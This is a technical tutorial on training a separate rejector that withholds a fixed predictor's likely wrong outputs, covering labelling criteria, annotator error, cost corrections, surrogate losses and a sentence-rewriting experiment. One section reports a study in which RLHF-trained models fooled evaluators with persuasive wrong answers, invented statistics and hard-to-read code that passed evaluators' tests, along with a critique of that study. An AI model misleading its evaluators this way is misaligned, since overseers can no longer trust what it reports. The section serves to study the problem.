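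In other cases, a developer can settle the question with a pilot that collects severities for the first hundred or so wrong outputs and checks whether the average severity differs much between kinds of input. If mild and severe errors are mixed in the same proportions everywhere, m(x) is constant and a single rejection cost is enough, however much individual errors differ. If the averages do differ, the quantity (1 − η(x)) · |m(x) − m̄|, averaged over inputs, gives a rough limit on how much expected loss ignoring the difference would add. When that limit is well below the rejection cost, collecting more yes-or-no judgements is a better use of further labelling effort.

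## Defining a correct output and collecting the labels

The rejection loss requires every output to be labelled correct or incorrect, so someone has to define "correct" before labelling starts. In the sentence-rewriting study by Mohri and colleagues, the error rate is either 11% or 49%, depending on one choice in that definition.

Labelling begins with a sample of inputs like those the system will receive in use and the fixed predictor's output for each. The predictor should not have been trained on these inputs, because it would probably do better on them than on new ones. Mohri and colleagues drew sentences at random from English Wikipedia. They left out every sentence that the predictor had classed as impossible to rewrite or as needing no change, so their labels cover only attempted rewrites.

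The sample should also keep the natural proportion of right and wrong outputs. People who train classifiers often balance the two classes, for instance by discarding most of the correct examples, but this shifts every estimate of η(x), the probability that the output is correct. If a developer balances a sample from 89% correct outputs to 50%, the estimated odds of being correct fall by a factor of about 8 for every input. With a rejection cost of c = 0.05, the rejector would then release an output only if its true chance of being correct was above 99.4%, instead of the intended 95%.

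### Writing the criterion

Mohri and colleagues turned Choi and colleagues' definition of a valid rewrite into a check on the predictor's edits. The predictor's additions must be correct, and its deletions must not change the meaning. An annotator can check one edit at a time, but Mohri and colleagues still found the task difficult, and some rewrites took several minutes to judge.

A criterion has to specify which errors count. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) induced particular false claims in answers based on source passages, and labelled each answer by whether it contained the induced claim. Language models then judged whether the answers contained any factual error. They flagged some answers that did not contain the induced claim, which looked like false alarms. Human reviewers examined 25 of these cases and found a different, real error in 22. Two others had the wrong label, one was unclear,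 and none was a false alarm. A rejector trained on the induced-claim labels would have learned to release answers with every other kind of error.

The definition of a correct output also has to specify how serious an error must be to make the output incorrect. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches mathematical solutions for possible errors and classifies each one as not a real error, a minor error, or an error serious enough to invalidate the solution. They point out that a minor error may be acceptable in a proof sketch but cause a severe accident in production. Annotators therefore need to know what people will use the output for.

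### Choosing the categories and merging them

Some outputs fit neither "yes" nor "no". Mohri and colleagues give the example of a paragraph that refers only to "Taylor", in an article titled "Goldie Taylor". The predictor inserted "Goldie", which is probably right, but only the title supports it, and the paragraph could conceivably be about a relative. They gave such rewrites a third label, "title".

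Of the 2,000 rewrites, 1,019 were labeled "yes", 761 "title" and 220 "no". Mohri and colleagues counted "title" as "yes" because a Wikipedia title is likely to identify the right person or thing. That left 220 errors, or 11%. They add that this choice would be less safe for novels, where a paragraph deep within a chapter has little connection to the title.

Counting "title" as "no" would give 981 errors, an error rate of 49%. Even a perfect rejector could then release only 53.6% of the outputs at 95% precision, down from 93.7% with the same predictor and outputs. Leaving out the 761 doubtful rewrites would give an error rate of 17.8%, but the system would still encounter such sentences in use, and the rejector would have no labels to learn from for them.

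Merging "title" into "yes" also hides any "title" rewrite that is false. If one in twenty "title" rewrites were false, there would be 38 more errors, and the true error rate would be 12.9%. All 38 would be labelled "yes", so a rejector could not learn to withhold them, even from many similar examples. Recording the three categories separately and merging them afterwards is safer. A developer who moves from encyclopaedia articles to novels can then redo the merge without having anyone reread the old rewrites.

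In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) asked the chatbot BlenderBot trivia questions from the TriviaQA collection, of which it answered only about 5% correctly. Annotators marked each answer as absurd or missing, incorrect but not absurd, correct with a false addition, or correct with no false addition. The researchers counted both kinds of correct answer as correct and the rest as incorrect.

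Three annotators judged each of 2,000 answers. All three chose the same category out of four for 69.15% of the answers, and after the categories were merged, all three agreed on 94.35%. The difference of about 25 points comes from disagreements that don't matter to a rejector, such as whether a wrong answer was also absurd. Mielke and colleagues used four categories to guide the annotators and reduce ambiguity, so the extra categories may have been useful even though they were later merged.

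Overall agreement is a poor measure of how reliably people recognise a rare class, so the 94.35% agreement is less impressive than it looks. About 94% of the answers were wrong, and three annotators who each marked 94% of answers incorrect at random would all agree about 84% of the time. At least one annotator dissented on 5.65% of the answers, almost as many as the 5.7% that were correct.

The merge also determines what a released answer may contain. BlenderBot's reply that Vishnu and Shiva are gods of Hinduism, Buddhism and Jainism received the merged label "correct". A third of the answers with that label contained a false addition. A developer who wanted to release only answers free of false statements would have to count answers with false additions as errors, which would lower BlenderBot's share of correct answers from 5.7% to 3.8%.

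### What annotators may consult

Annotators can use a reference answer as an aid without marking every different answer wrong, but the instructions have to include this rule. One TriviaQA question asks for the name of the tool used to sharpen a knife, and the accepted answers are "steel" and its variants. BlenderBot answered "a whetstone", which is also true. Two of Mielke and colleagues' annotators marked it wrong and one marked it correct. The researchers attribute this split to uncertainty about how to grade a true answer that is missing from the list.

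Such cases are uncommon enough with short factual answers that automatic matching works fairly well, and far better than it does on rewritten sentences. Mielke and colleagues checked whether any accepted answer appeared in the chatbot's reply. According to the human labels, 85% of the replies that passed this test were correct (its precision), and 91% of the correct replies passed (its recall).

Labelers need more material to judge longer outputs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts graded 48 solutions using a screen that showed the problem, the official marking scheme with points for each criterion, a reference solution and the solution to grade. They also wrote a reason for every score, which helps graders find out later why they disagreed.

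Even with a reference answer, it can be unclear whether an output is correct. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in science and engineering judged a model's answers to math problems using reference answers. Their labels matched those of GPT-4o mini, a small language model used as an automatic judge, on 90.9% to 94.8% of the answers, depending on the dataset.

### Labels for more than accuracy

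People can also judge qualities of an output that no reference answer would capture. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a rejector to withhold a prediction when its explanation is poor. Their predictor estimated the chance that a football shot would score. The explanation used arrows to show how much each of five features, such as the distance to the goal, had raised or lowered the estimate.

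They recruited 175 people who watch and play football. Each judged 30 explanations, which gave five judgements for each of 1,050 shots. The annotators first saw only the prediction and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5. They then saw the explanation and rated how consistent it was with how they would explain the prediction themselves. The researchers put the two questions on separate screens so that opinions about the prediction would influence the explanation rating less.

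The researchers excluded participants who failed attention checks, gave every explanation the same score, or never marked a feature as misused, which left 149 people. They also dropped every explanation whose scores had a standard deviation above 1.25, which left 718 of the 1,050. An explanation with an average score below 3 counted as low quality.

Dropping almost a third of the explanations gives cleaner labels but a less realistic sample. For example, scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 average 3, which would count as high quality even though two of the five people completely disagreed with the explanation. The filter removes such cases from both the training and test data, but they would still occur when the rejector is in use, so results on the remaining 718 explanations are probably too favourable.

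The labels added information that the predictor's confidence lacked. Stradiotti and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen good explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen poor one. The predictor's confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, about the same as guessing, while the rejector trained on the labels had an AUROC of 0.64.

Experiments on five other datasets used simulated human judgements and counted an explanation as acceptable only if it reflected how the predictor worked, stayed much the same when recomputed, and relied on plausible features. Between 27% and 60% of the explanations failed at least one of these tests. Each further requirement can only lower the share of acceptable outputs. Recording each test's result separately lets a developer drop a requirement that makes the system abstain too often.

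### Combining several people's judgements

At least some of the outputs should have two or more independent labels, since a single label per output doesn't show how often annotators disagree. Recent studies of AI-written mathematical proofs do this routinely. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts graded 108 solutions separately, discussed their disagreements and refined the grading rules. In the main round, five experts graded the solutions, with two graders for more than 40% of them. The graders discussed any pair of scores more than one point apart on the 0-to-7 scale. They had to agree on whether a solution was incorrect, partly complete, nearly complete or fully correct.

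Experts still disagree after such preparation. *FormalTCS* (2026), a set of research problems in theoretical computer science, reports expert agreement of 86% on the core claims of papers, 90% on claims in ordinary language and 93% on formal proofs. Agreement was higher on more formal material.

The meaning of η depends on how the developer merges the annotators' votes. Suppose 90% of readers would accept a certain kind of rewrite, and five annotators judge each example. A majority will accept it 99.1% of the time, so a rejector trained on the majority label with c = 0.05 would release it, even though one reader in ten would object. That is fine if the objections are mistakes in applying a clear rule, because the majority vote corrects them. If the aim is to satisfy 95% of readers, the rejector should train on the individual votes. To do this, the developer only has to replace the 0-or-1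 error indicator in the rejection loss with the share of annotators who called the output wrong.

Annotators disagree much more about severity than they usually do about correctness. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) analysed a dataset of Instagram comments in which five annotators rated how severe each comment was as cyberbullying. They were unanimous on only 4.1% of 9,553 abusive comments. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.19 across the three levels of severity. The annotators had a rubric with examples, so Bisharat and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the subjectivity of the task rather than to vague instructions.

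This makes severity labels harder to use, but not unusable. The expected loss depends only on the average severity of the errors, so disagreement that averages out adds noise without biasing the rejector. Taking the majority label would lose information about that average, because three votes for moderate and two for severe would give the same label as five votes for moderate.

### How annotator mistakes change the rule

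Suppose now that the criterion is clear and that annotators sometimes misapply it. Let u be the share of wrong outputs that they pass, and v the share of right outputs that they fail. If neither share varies with the input, an output with probability η of being correct gets a "yes" with probability

(1 − v)η + u(1 − η) = u + (1 − u − v)η.

A rejector that learns from these labels treats this as the probability of correctness and releases the output when it exceeds 1 − c, which means when

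η > (1 − c − u) / (1 − u − v).

The formula follows from a general lemma about yes-or-no labels, proved in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016). The formula requires u + v to be below 1. If the sum equals 1, right and wrong outputs are equally likely to get a "yes", so the labels contain no information about which outputs are right.

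The highest chance of error that the rule tolerates is therefore (c − v) / (1 − u − v). For c = 0.05, some combinations give:

| Wrong outputs passed (u) | Right outputs failed (v) | Highest tolerated chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 6.25% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 5.1% |
| 0 | 0.02 | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | none (rejects everything) |

When the precision target is high, annotators who fail right outputs do far more damage than annotators who pass wrong ones. Annotators who miss a fifth of all errors only raise the tolerance from 5% to 6.25%. If they also fail one right output in twenty, even an output that is certain to be correct gets a "yes" only 95% of the time, which does not exceed the 95% threshold. The rejector withholds everything whenever v, the rate of failing right outputs, is at least as large as the tolerance c, regardless of u, the rate of passing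 wrong ones.

Ordinary levels of disagreement can cause this. If two experts make independent mistakes at the same rate in both directions and agree 93% of the time, each is wrong about 3.6% of the time. Labels from one such expert would reduce the tolerated chance of error from 5% to 1.5%. At 86% agreement, each expert is wrong about 7.6% of the time, and a rejector with c = 0.05 would release nothing. String matching on TriviaQA has the same problem. It marked as wrong 9% of the answers that people had marked correct, so without a correction it would be unsuitable for labelling a better predictor's answers at c = 0.05.

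The correction is simple if u and v are known. Training with a rejection cost of

c′ = v + c(1 − u − v)

restores the intended rule. With u = 0.2, v = 0.05 and c = 0.05, the adjusted cost is 0.0875, and the rejector again releases an output when its true chance of being correct exceeds 95%. The correction works because constant mistake rates change the apparent probabilities without changing their order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes the same point about sorting particle data: noisy labels are enough to learn the best ranking, and the only difficulty is finding the threshold.

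An audit can estimate the unknown rates. Suppose annotators fail 11% of outputs, all of them correctly, and an expert carefully rechecks 200 of the outputs they passed. If six of the 200 are wrong, the annotators have missed errors in about 2.7% of all outputs. The true error rate is then about 13.7%, and u is about 0.2. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six errors, and one standard error either side gives a range of about 0.13 to 0.25. The expert should also recheck some of the failed outputs, because even a small v has a large effect.

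The audit needs more accurate labels than the original ones. Suppose the same annotators label the test set, marking 20% of wrong outputs as correct (u = 0.2) and no correct outputs as wrong (v = 0). A group of outputs with a 6.25% error rate will then appear to have a 5% error rate, and the system will seem to meet its target.

### When wrong outputs are persuasive

The formula assumes that annotators are equally likely to pass any wrong output, but some errors are obvious and others come with a convincing argument. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people pass a model's wrong outputs before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people are predicted to rate highly. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to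 judge a computer program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

After training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators passed on the questions about passages rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models' accuracy barely improved. Their wrong answers about passages had more consistent arguments and more believable fabricated evidence, including invented statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the rise on programs was not due to less effort.

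Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the passage questions never saw the passage. The model in training saw so little of it that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could learn little except how to sound right. They reran only one setting, with the full passages and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the model gain reward while becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

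Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for labelling, because u depends on how an error is presented, whatever caused the presentation to improve. People marked 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs as correct even when the models had not yet gone through RLHF, and they marked more as correct when the arguments were better.

If annotators miss errors at different rates on different inputs, their labels can rank the inputs in the wrong order. Suppose the outputs on input A are wrong 10% of the time, but are so persuasive that annotators accept 65% of the errors. The outputs on input B are wrong 6% of the time, and annotators accept 10% of the errors. If annotators also accept every correct output, A gets a "yes" 96.5% of the time and B gets one 94.6% of the time. With c = 0.05, the rejector releases A and withholds B, although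 A is more likely to be wrong and both should be withheld. No single threshold on these labels withholds A and releases B, and more labels from the same annotators would only make the rejector learn the wrong order more reliably.

Menon and colleagues show that uneven mistakes preserve the ranking if the two kinds of mistake are equally common on each input, and if mistakes are most common on borderline inputs, where η is near one half, and become rarer towards either extreme. (Their exact condition is somewhat weaker.) Mistakes due to difficulty could meet these conditions, but mistakes due to persuasion don't, because persuasion raises u without raising v. Even when the ranking is preserved, the threshold generally moves. If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, only a threshold of one half stays the same, so the threshold of 0.95 used by a rejector with c = 0.05 would move.

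Annotators who cannot check an output themselves are especially easy to persuade. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people with a high-school education to judge a model's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems. Half the answers were wrong, and people who saw only the answer accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones and 60.4% of the right ones. Their u and v add up to 0.94, so the labels carried almost no information. With half the answers correct, roughly 260 such labels would provide as much information as one accurate label.

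Showing people an argument for the answer increased their acceptance of right answers to 74.0% and of wrong answers to 58.0%. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, the lowest rate for wrong answers among the study's five formats. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

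Related evidence from language models suggests that a specific objection makes checking easier. Nie and colleagues had a language model judge whole solutions and, separately, judge whether one proposed error was real and substantial. Its AUROC was 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. A list of suspected errors to confirm or dismiss might help annotators in the same way, particularly when time is short. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), for example, 13 expert judges helped check more than 5,000 proofs within four weeks and could not reasonably spend hours on each problem.

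High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out persuasive errors, because the same error can convince all of them. A better check is to run the expert audit separately on the kinds of output most likely to persuade, such as long arguments and answers with many citations or statistics. If u differs between kinds, each kind needs its own adjusted rejection cost. In the earlier example, the adjusted costs are 0.0175 for A and 0.045 for B, and training with them makes the rejector withhold both.

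## Training a separate rejector on the labels

Training a rejector on correctness labels is a two-class classification problem. The examples are the fixed predictor's outputs, and the classes are "correct" and "wrong". The developer has to choose what information the rejector receives and which loss to minimise. The rejection loss is unsuitable for training because it jumps at r = 0 and is flat everywhere else, so a small change to the rejector usually leaves the loss unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust. Developers instead minimise a smooth replacement called a surrogate loss.

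### What the rejector receives

Mohri and colleagues used a second large text model, T5X 1.1 XXL, as the rejector. It could already rewrite sentences, and they trained it further on the labels, limiting its answer to a single token, "yes" or "no". For each rewritten sentence, they joined the title and subtitle of the Wikipedia page, the paragraph and the predictor's rewrite as its input, with markers between the parts.

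In principle, the rejector doesn't need the rewrite as input, because a fixed predictor always gives the same output for the same input. But it would then have to infer what the predictor had written before it could predict whether that was correct. Hendrickx and colleagues call a rejector "separated" if it shares no information with the predictor. Developers typically use separated rejectors only to detect inputs unlike the training data. To detect inputs that resemble the training data but that the predictor gets wrong, the rejector needs information from the predictor.

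The rejector can also take the predictor's confidence as an input. In their image experiments, Mohri and colleagues gave the rejector the picture and the probability that the predictor had assigned to its answer, and they found that including the probability was important. The sentence rejector received only text. Adding the predictor's score there would have taken little extra work, and the rejector could have learned from the labels when to discount it.

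### Cross-entropy, plain and weighted

The usual loss for a two-class problem is cross-entropy. If the rejector estimates a probability p that an output is correct, the loss is −log p for a correct output and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. For outputs that are correct with probability η, the average loss is lowest at p = η. A rejector trained with cross-entropy therefore learns to estimate η directly, and the rejection cost c is used only after training, when the system releases outputs with p above 1 − c. If the estimates are biased, a developer can instead choose the threshold using additional labelled outputs.

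The rejection cost can also enter the training. Mohri and colleagues rewrite the rejection loss as

ℓ(r, x, a) = (1 − c) · 1[a = −1] · 1[r(x) > 0] + c · 1[a = +1] · 1[r(x) ≤ 0] + c · 1[a = −1]

The last term does not depend on r, so training can ignore it. The remaining terms define a two-class problem with a penalty of 1 − c for releasing a wrong output and c for withholding a correct one. Cost-weighted cross-entropy accounts for this difference by multiplying the loss on every correct output by c/(1 − c). At c = 0.05 that weight is 1/19, so the 1,780 correct rewrites have the same total weight as about 94 wrong ones.

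With the weights, p no longer estimates η. Its best value is 0.32 at η = 0.90, 0.5 at η = 0.95 and 0.63 at η = 0.97. The system should release outputs with p above 0.5.

### Deriving the surrogate loss

Mohri and colleagues propose a different loss, adapted from one that Cortes and colleagues had used to train a predictor and rejector together:

S(r, a) = exp(α(r − a)/2) + c · exp(−βr)

Here a is +1 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one, and α and β are positive constants. This loss is never smaller than the rejection loss, as a term-by-term comparison shows.

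The rejection loss is 1 when a = −1 and r > 0. In that case r − a is positive, so exp(α(r − a)/2) is greater than 1. The loss is c when r ≤ 0, and then −βr is zero or positive, so c · exp(−βr) is at least c. Exponentials are always positive, so neither term falls below zero when the corresponding part of the loss is zero.

A low average of S thus guarantees a low average rejection loss, but the bound is loose. With c = 0.05 and α = 4, a wrong output at r = 0 has a surrogate loss of 7.44 but a rejection loss of 0.05. A rejector that minimizes a loose bound may not minimize the rejection loss, so α and β need to be chosen together.

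### Placing zero at the right threshold

Consider all outputs with the same probability of correctness η. Their average surrogate loss is

I(η) · exp(αr/2) + c · exp(−βr), where I(η) = η · exp(−α/2) + (1 − η) · exp(α/2).

The first term grows with r and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives the r with the lowest average loss:

r = 2/(α + 2β) · log[(2βc/α) / I(η)]

This is positive exactly when I(η) is below 2βc/α. The best rule for releasing an output requires a positive r exactly when η is above 1 − c. Since I(η) falls as η rises, the two conditions agree for every η if 2βc/α equals I(1 − c), that is, if

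2βc/α = c · exp(α/2) + (1 − c) · exp(−α/2).

For c = 0.05 and α = 4, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 7.389 + 0.95 × 0.135 = 0.498, so β is about 19.9. The best r is then about +0.016 at η = 0.97, exactly 0 at η = 0.95, and −0.025 at η = 0.90. It reaches only +0.059 for an output that is certain to be correct and −0.123 for one that is certain to be wrong.

Changing β while keeping α at 4 moves the threshold. With β = 10, the rejector should release only outputs with more than a 98.4% chance of being correct, and with β = 30, only those with more than a 91.5% chance. With β = 5, it should withhold even outputs that are certain to be correct. The condition determines β once a developer has chosen c and α. Mohri and colleagues set α to 4 for the sentence task without searching for a better value.

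### What the consistency bound promises

Let E_ℓ(r) be a rejector's average rejection loss over all inputs and E_S(r) its average surrogate loss. A star marks the lowest value that any rejector could reach. Mohri and colleagues state that if α and β satisfy the condition above, then for every rejector

E_ℓ(r) − E_ℓ* ≤ K · √(E_S(r) − E_S*)

K = 2 / (exp(α/2) − exp(−α/2)) · √((c + I) · I / c), with I = I(1 − c).

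A rejector whose surrogate loss is close to the minimum also has a rejection loss close to the minimum. Because of the square root, reducing the excess surrogate loss by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the excess rejection loss by a factor of 10. The proof considers each input separately. On an input where the rejector is on the wrong side of the threshold, its excess rejection loss is |η − (1 − c)|. The surrogate is convex in r, so its smallest excess on the wrong side is at r = 0, and the proof only needs to compare the two losses there.

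The stated K is too small. Suppose, for example, that c = 0.05 and α = 4, so that K is 0.64, and that every output is wrong. A rejector that always returns a number just above zero releases everything, so its rejection loss is 1, which exceeds the minimum of 0.05 by 0.95. Its surrogate loss is about 7.44, which exceeds the minimum of 6.36 by 1.08, so the bound would limit the excess rejection loss to 0.67. The error comes from an inequality that Mohri and colleagues prove for a limited range and then apply outside it, to outputs that are very likely wrong. Raising K to 0.92 corrects the bound for these values of c and α, so the square-root relation still holds.

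Even when repaired, the bound guarantees little about a rejector trained on 2,000 labels. It applies to the average surrogate loss over all inputs, while a developer can only minimise the average over the training examples, and it does not specify how many examples are enough. The bound also adds nothing until the surrogate loss is within about 0.003 of its minimum, because withholding everything already keeps the excess rejection loss at or below 0.05. For comparison, a rejector that returned 0 for all 2,000 rewrites would have a surrogate loss of 0.98.

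For a limited family of rejectors, the bound has extra terms called minimizability gaps. A gap is the difference between the lowest average loss that a single rejector in the family can reach and the average of the lowest losses reachable on each input separately. Mohri and colleagues say that one cannot hope to estimate or minimise it. They extend the bound to linear models and to networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than the model they trained.

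They also advise against plain cross-entropy because it has no known guarantee, but one follows from two standard facts. A system that releases outputs with p above 1 − c has an excess rejection loss of at most the average of |p − η|, by the argument of Li and colleagues. Pinsker's inequality, which relates differences in probability to differences in log loss, limits that average to √(D/2), where D is the excess cross-entropy. The excess rejection loss is therefore at most about 0.71√D, which is the same square-root relation.

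Cost-weighted cross-entropy also has a consistency guarantee. In *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove consistency bounds for logistic, exponential and other losses weighted by the cost of each mistake. (Mao and Zhong also co-wrote the sentence-rewriting study.) In *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025) write that this result does not extend to problems described by a single cost parameter, such as c. However, Mao and colleagues list that kind of problem as a special case of their loss. Consistency is therefore no longer a reason to choose the exponential surrogate over the alternatives.

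### The sentence-rewriting experiment

Mohri and colleagues split their 2,000 labelled rewrites into 1,500 for training and 500 for validation, and did this four times so that each rewrite was used for validation once. They calculated r for the surrogate loss by subtracting 0.5 from the model's probability of "yes". They trained a separate rejector for each of seven values of c.

If a share b of all outputs is correct, the highest possible coverage at a precision target p is b/p, or 100% if b exceeds p. The last column of the table applies this formula with b = 0.89.

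| Rejection cost c | Precision | Coverage | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (adjusted threshold) | 91.5% | 94.9% | 97.3% |
| 0.15 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| 0.10 | 93.8% | 91.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.07 | 94.5% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.05 | 94.9% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.04 | 95.3% | 86.3% | 93.4% |
| 0.03 | 96.9% | 62.1% | 91.8% |
| 0.02 | 98.3% | 44.8% | 90.5% |
| 0.02 (adjusted threshold) | 99.6% | 24.7% | 89.4% |

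The study's main text reports an error rate of 5.1% at 90.6% coverage, with c = 0.07. Its table lists an error rate of 5.5% for that setting, and 5.1% only at c = 0.05, where coverage is 88.1%. The study also says coverage is about 3 points below the highest possible, but the table's figures put it 3.6 points below at c = 0.07 and 5.7 points below at c = 0.05.

This has little effect on the comparison with the two baselines. The first, MaxProb, releases an output when the predictor's own score is high enough. The second is the same T5X model trained with plain cross-entropy. The next table compares coverage at similar precision, with the precision in brackets after each coverage figure.

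| Surrogate loss | Cross-entropy | MaxProb |
|---|---|---|
| 91.2% (93.8%) | 67.7% (93.9%) | 46.7% (93.8%) |
| 88.1% (94.9%) | 64.4% (94.9%) | 40.5% (94.2%) |
| 62.1% (96.9%) | 50.9% (96.5%) | 22.5% (97.2%) |
| 44.8% (98.3%) | 29.8% (98.1%) | 16.8% (98.3%) |

At about 95% precision, coverage was 24 percentage points higher with the surrogate loss than with cross-entropy, and more than twice as high as with MaxProb. Over all 2,000 rewrites, this amounts to releasing about 1,760, with 90 wrong, and withholding about 240, with 130 wrong. The rejector caught nearly 60% of the errors while withholding about 6% of the good rewrites.

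The rejector did less well on the loss it was meant to minimise. At c = 0.05, its average rejection loss was 0.881 × 0.051 + 0.119 × 0.05, or 0.051, while withholding every rewrite would have given 0.050. It also did worse than complete abstention at c = 0.04 (0.046 against 0.040) and c = 0.03 (0.031 against 0.030). A rejector beats complete abstention only if its precision is above 1 − c, and at these three values of c its precision was slightly too low. At c = 0.07 and c = 0.10, its losses were 0.056 and 0.065, well below the 0.07 and 0.10 that complete abstention would have given.

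So the surrogate loss produced a good ranking, but its built-in threshold of zero was too lenient for small c. An accurate rejector with c = 0.05 would release only outputs with more than a 95% chance of being correct, and their average precision would be higher still. With hindsight, a developer whose true c was 0.05 would have done better with the rejector trained at c = 0.02. Its rejection loss at c = 0.05 is 0.035, compared with 0.041 for the cross-entropy rejector with a target of 98% precision.

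Memorisation might explain the leniency. A large model can memorise the labels of 1,500 examples, and r then approaches +0.059 on the correct examples and −0.123 on the wrong ones. If the model interpolates between these two values on new inputs, r is zero when the weight on the correct value is 67%, not 95%. Whatever the cause, developers should check the zero threshold on held-out labels, although Mohri and colleagues count it as an advantage of the loss that no threshold has to be set.

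### How far to trust the comparison

The cross-entropy baseline had some disadvantages unrelated to its loss. Mohri and colleagues fitted its threshold on half of each validation set and tested it on the other half. Each half had 250 rewrites and about 27 errors. At 64% coverage and a 5% error rate, only about 8 released errors determine the threshold, so the results are unstable. Coverage varied between splits with a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 0.8 points for the surrogate at the same precision.

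Mohri and colleagues also chose an odd score for cross-entropy, the model's logit for "yes", which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. Adding the same constant to the logits of all possible tokens changes neither the probabilities nor the cross-entropy, so training does nothing to make the "yes" logit comparable from one input to the next. The surrogate's r came from the probability, which doesn't have this problem. Using the probability for both would have been fairer, as would fitting the threshold on more data.

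On the other hand, the baseline was tuned over three learning rates and several dropout rates, while α stayed at 4. Some of the gaps are also too large to attribute easily to an unlucky threshold. The 24-point gap at 95% precision is more than four times the standard error estimated from the variation between splits, though the 11-point gap at 97% precision is only about one and a half times the standard error. These standard errors are probably too small, since any two of the four training sets share two thirds of their examples.

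The larger limitation is that the experiment covers only one language task, one predictor and 220 errors, of which about 165 were available for training in each split. It also lacks a comparison with cost-weighted cross-entropy, which would have shown whether the advantage came from the particular loss or from taking c into account during training.

### Tests on images

Mohri and colleagues did include cost-weighted cross-entropy in two smaller experiments, on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Each dataset has ten classes, 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They trained the predictor, a five-layer network, on half of the training images and the rejectors on the other half.

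The predictor was right on 85.3% of the clothing test images and 79.1% of the characters, so coverage at 95% precision could be at most 90% and 83%. No method came near these limits. The surrogate loss generally gave higher coverage than the other methods, including cost-weighted cross-entropy, at the same precision, but the improvement was much smaller than on sentences.

The amount of data may be one reason. If the predictor was about as accurate on the rejector's half of the images as on the test set, the clothing rejector had roughly 4,400 errors to learn from, more than 25 times as many as the sentence rejector. With more errors, a rejector can estimate η more easily under any reasonable loss. But the image experiment also differed in other ways, including a better-calibrated predictor and a much smaller rejector, so comparing the two experiments cannot isolate the effect of the amount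 of data.

Mohri and colleagues also advise against cost-weighted losses because a cost-weighted method did not reach the best results in earlier work, and because the method splits a problem with many classes into one two-class problem per class, some with very few examples. Neither reason matters much for a fixed predictor, since there is only one two-class problem and the shortage of wrong outputs affects the surrogate loss too.

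### What a special loss can add

With unlimited data and a flexible enough rejector, the choice of loss does not affect the decisions. The best r for the surrogate always increases with η, so each value of r corresponds to one value of η. An r of 0.016 corresponds to an η of 0.97, just as a p of 0.97 does under cross-entropy. A special loss can help only when the rejector is too simple to represent η or has too few labels to learn it.

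Finocchiaro and colleagues give an example of a rejector that is too simple. In a version adapted to correct and wrong outputs, the two are equally common and each output has two features. The feature x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x₁ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation x₂ and a mean of +x₂ for correct outputs and −x₂ for wrong ones. The probability that an output is correct then depends only on the ratio x₁/x₂. At c = 0.05, the best rule is to release an output when x₁ > 1.47 · x₂, so the boundary is a sloping line.

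A linear model can represent this sloping line, but training with plain cross-entropy does not find it. Because the two groups mirror each other, the best linear model under cross-entropy ignores x₂, so any threshold on its output gives a vertical line, x₁ = t. Withholding everything gives a rejection loss of 0.050. The best vertical line reduces this to about 0.048, and the sloping line reduces it to 0.045. Training with a cost-weighted hinge loss, which is piecewise linear, does find the sloping line.

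Finocchiaro and colleagues found similar gaps on real datasets, particularly with very simple models. A large text model is not simple, so its advantage on the rewriting task, if real, is more likely due to the shortage of labels.

When labels are scarce, it matters which errors in estimating η the loss penalizes most. A small error adds training loss proportional to the squared error times a weight that depends on η. The table gives this weight relative to its value at the threshold, for c = 0.05 and α = 4.

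| True probability of correctness | Cross-entropy | Cost-weighted cross-entropy | Surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 2.6 |

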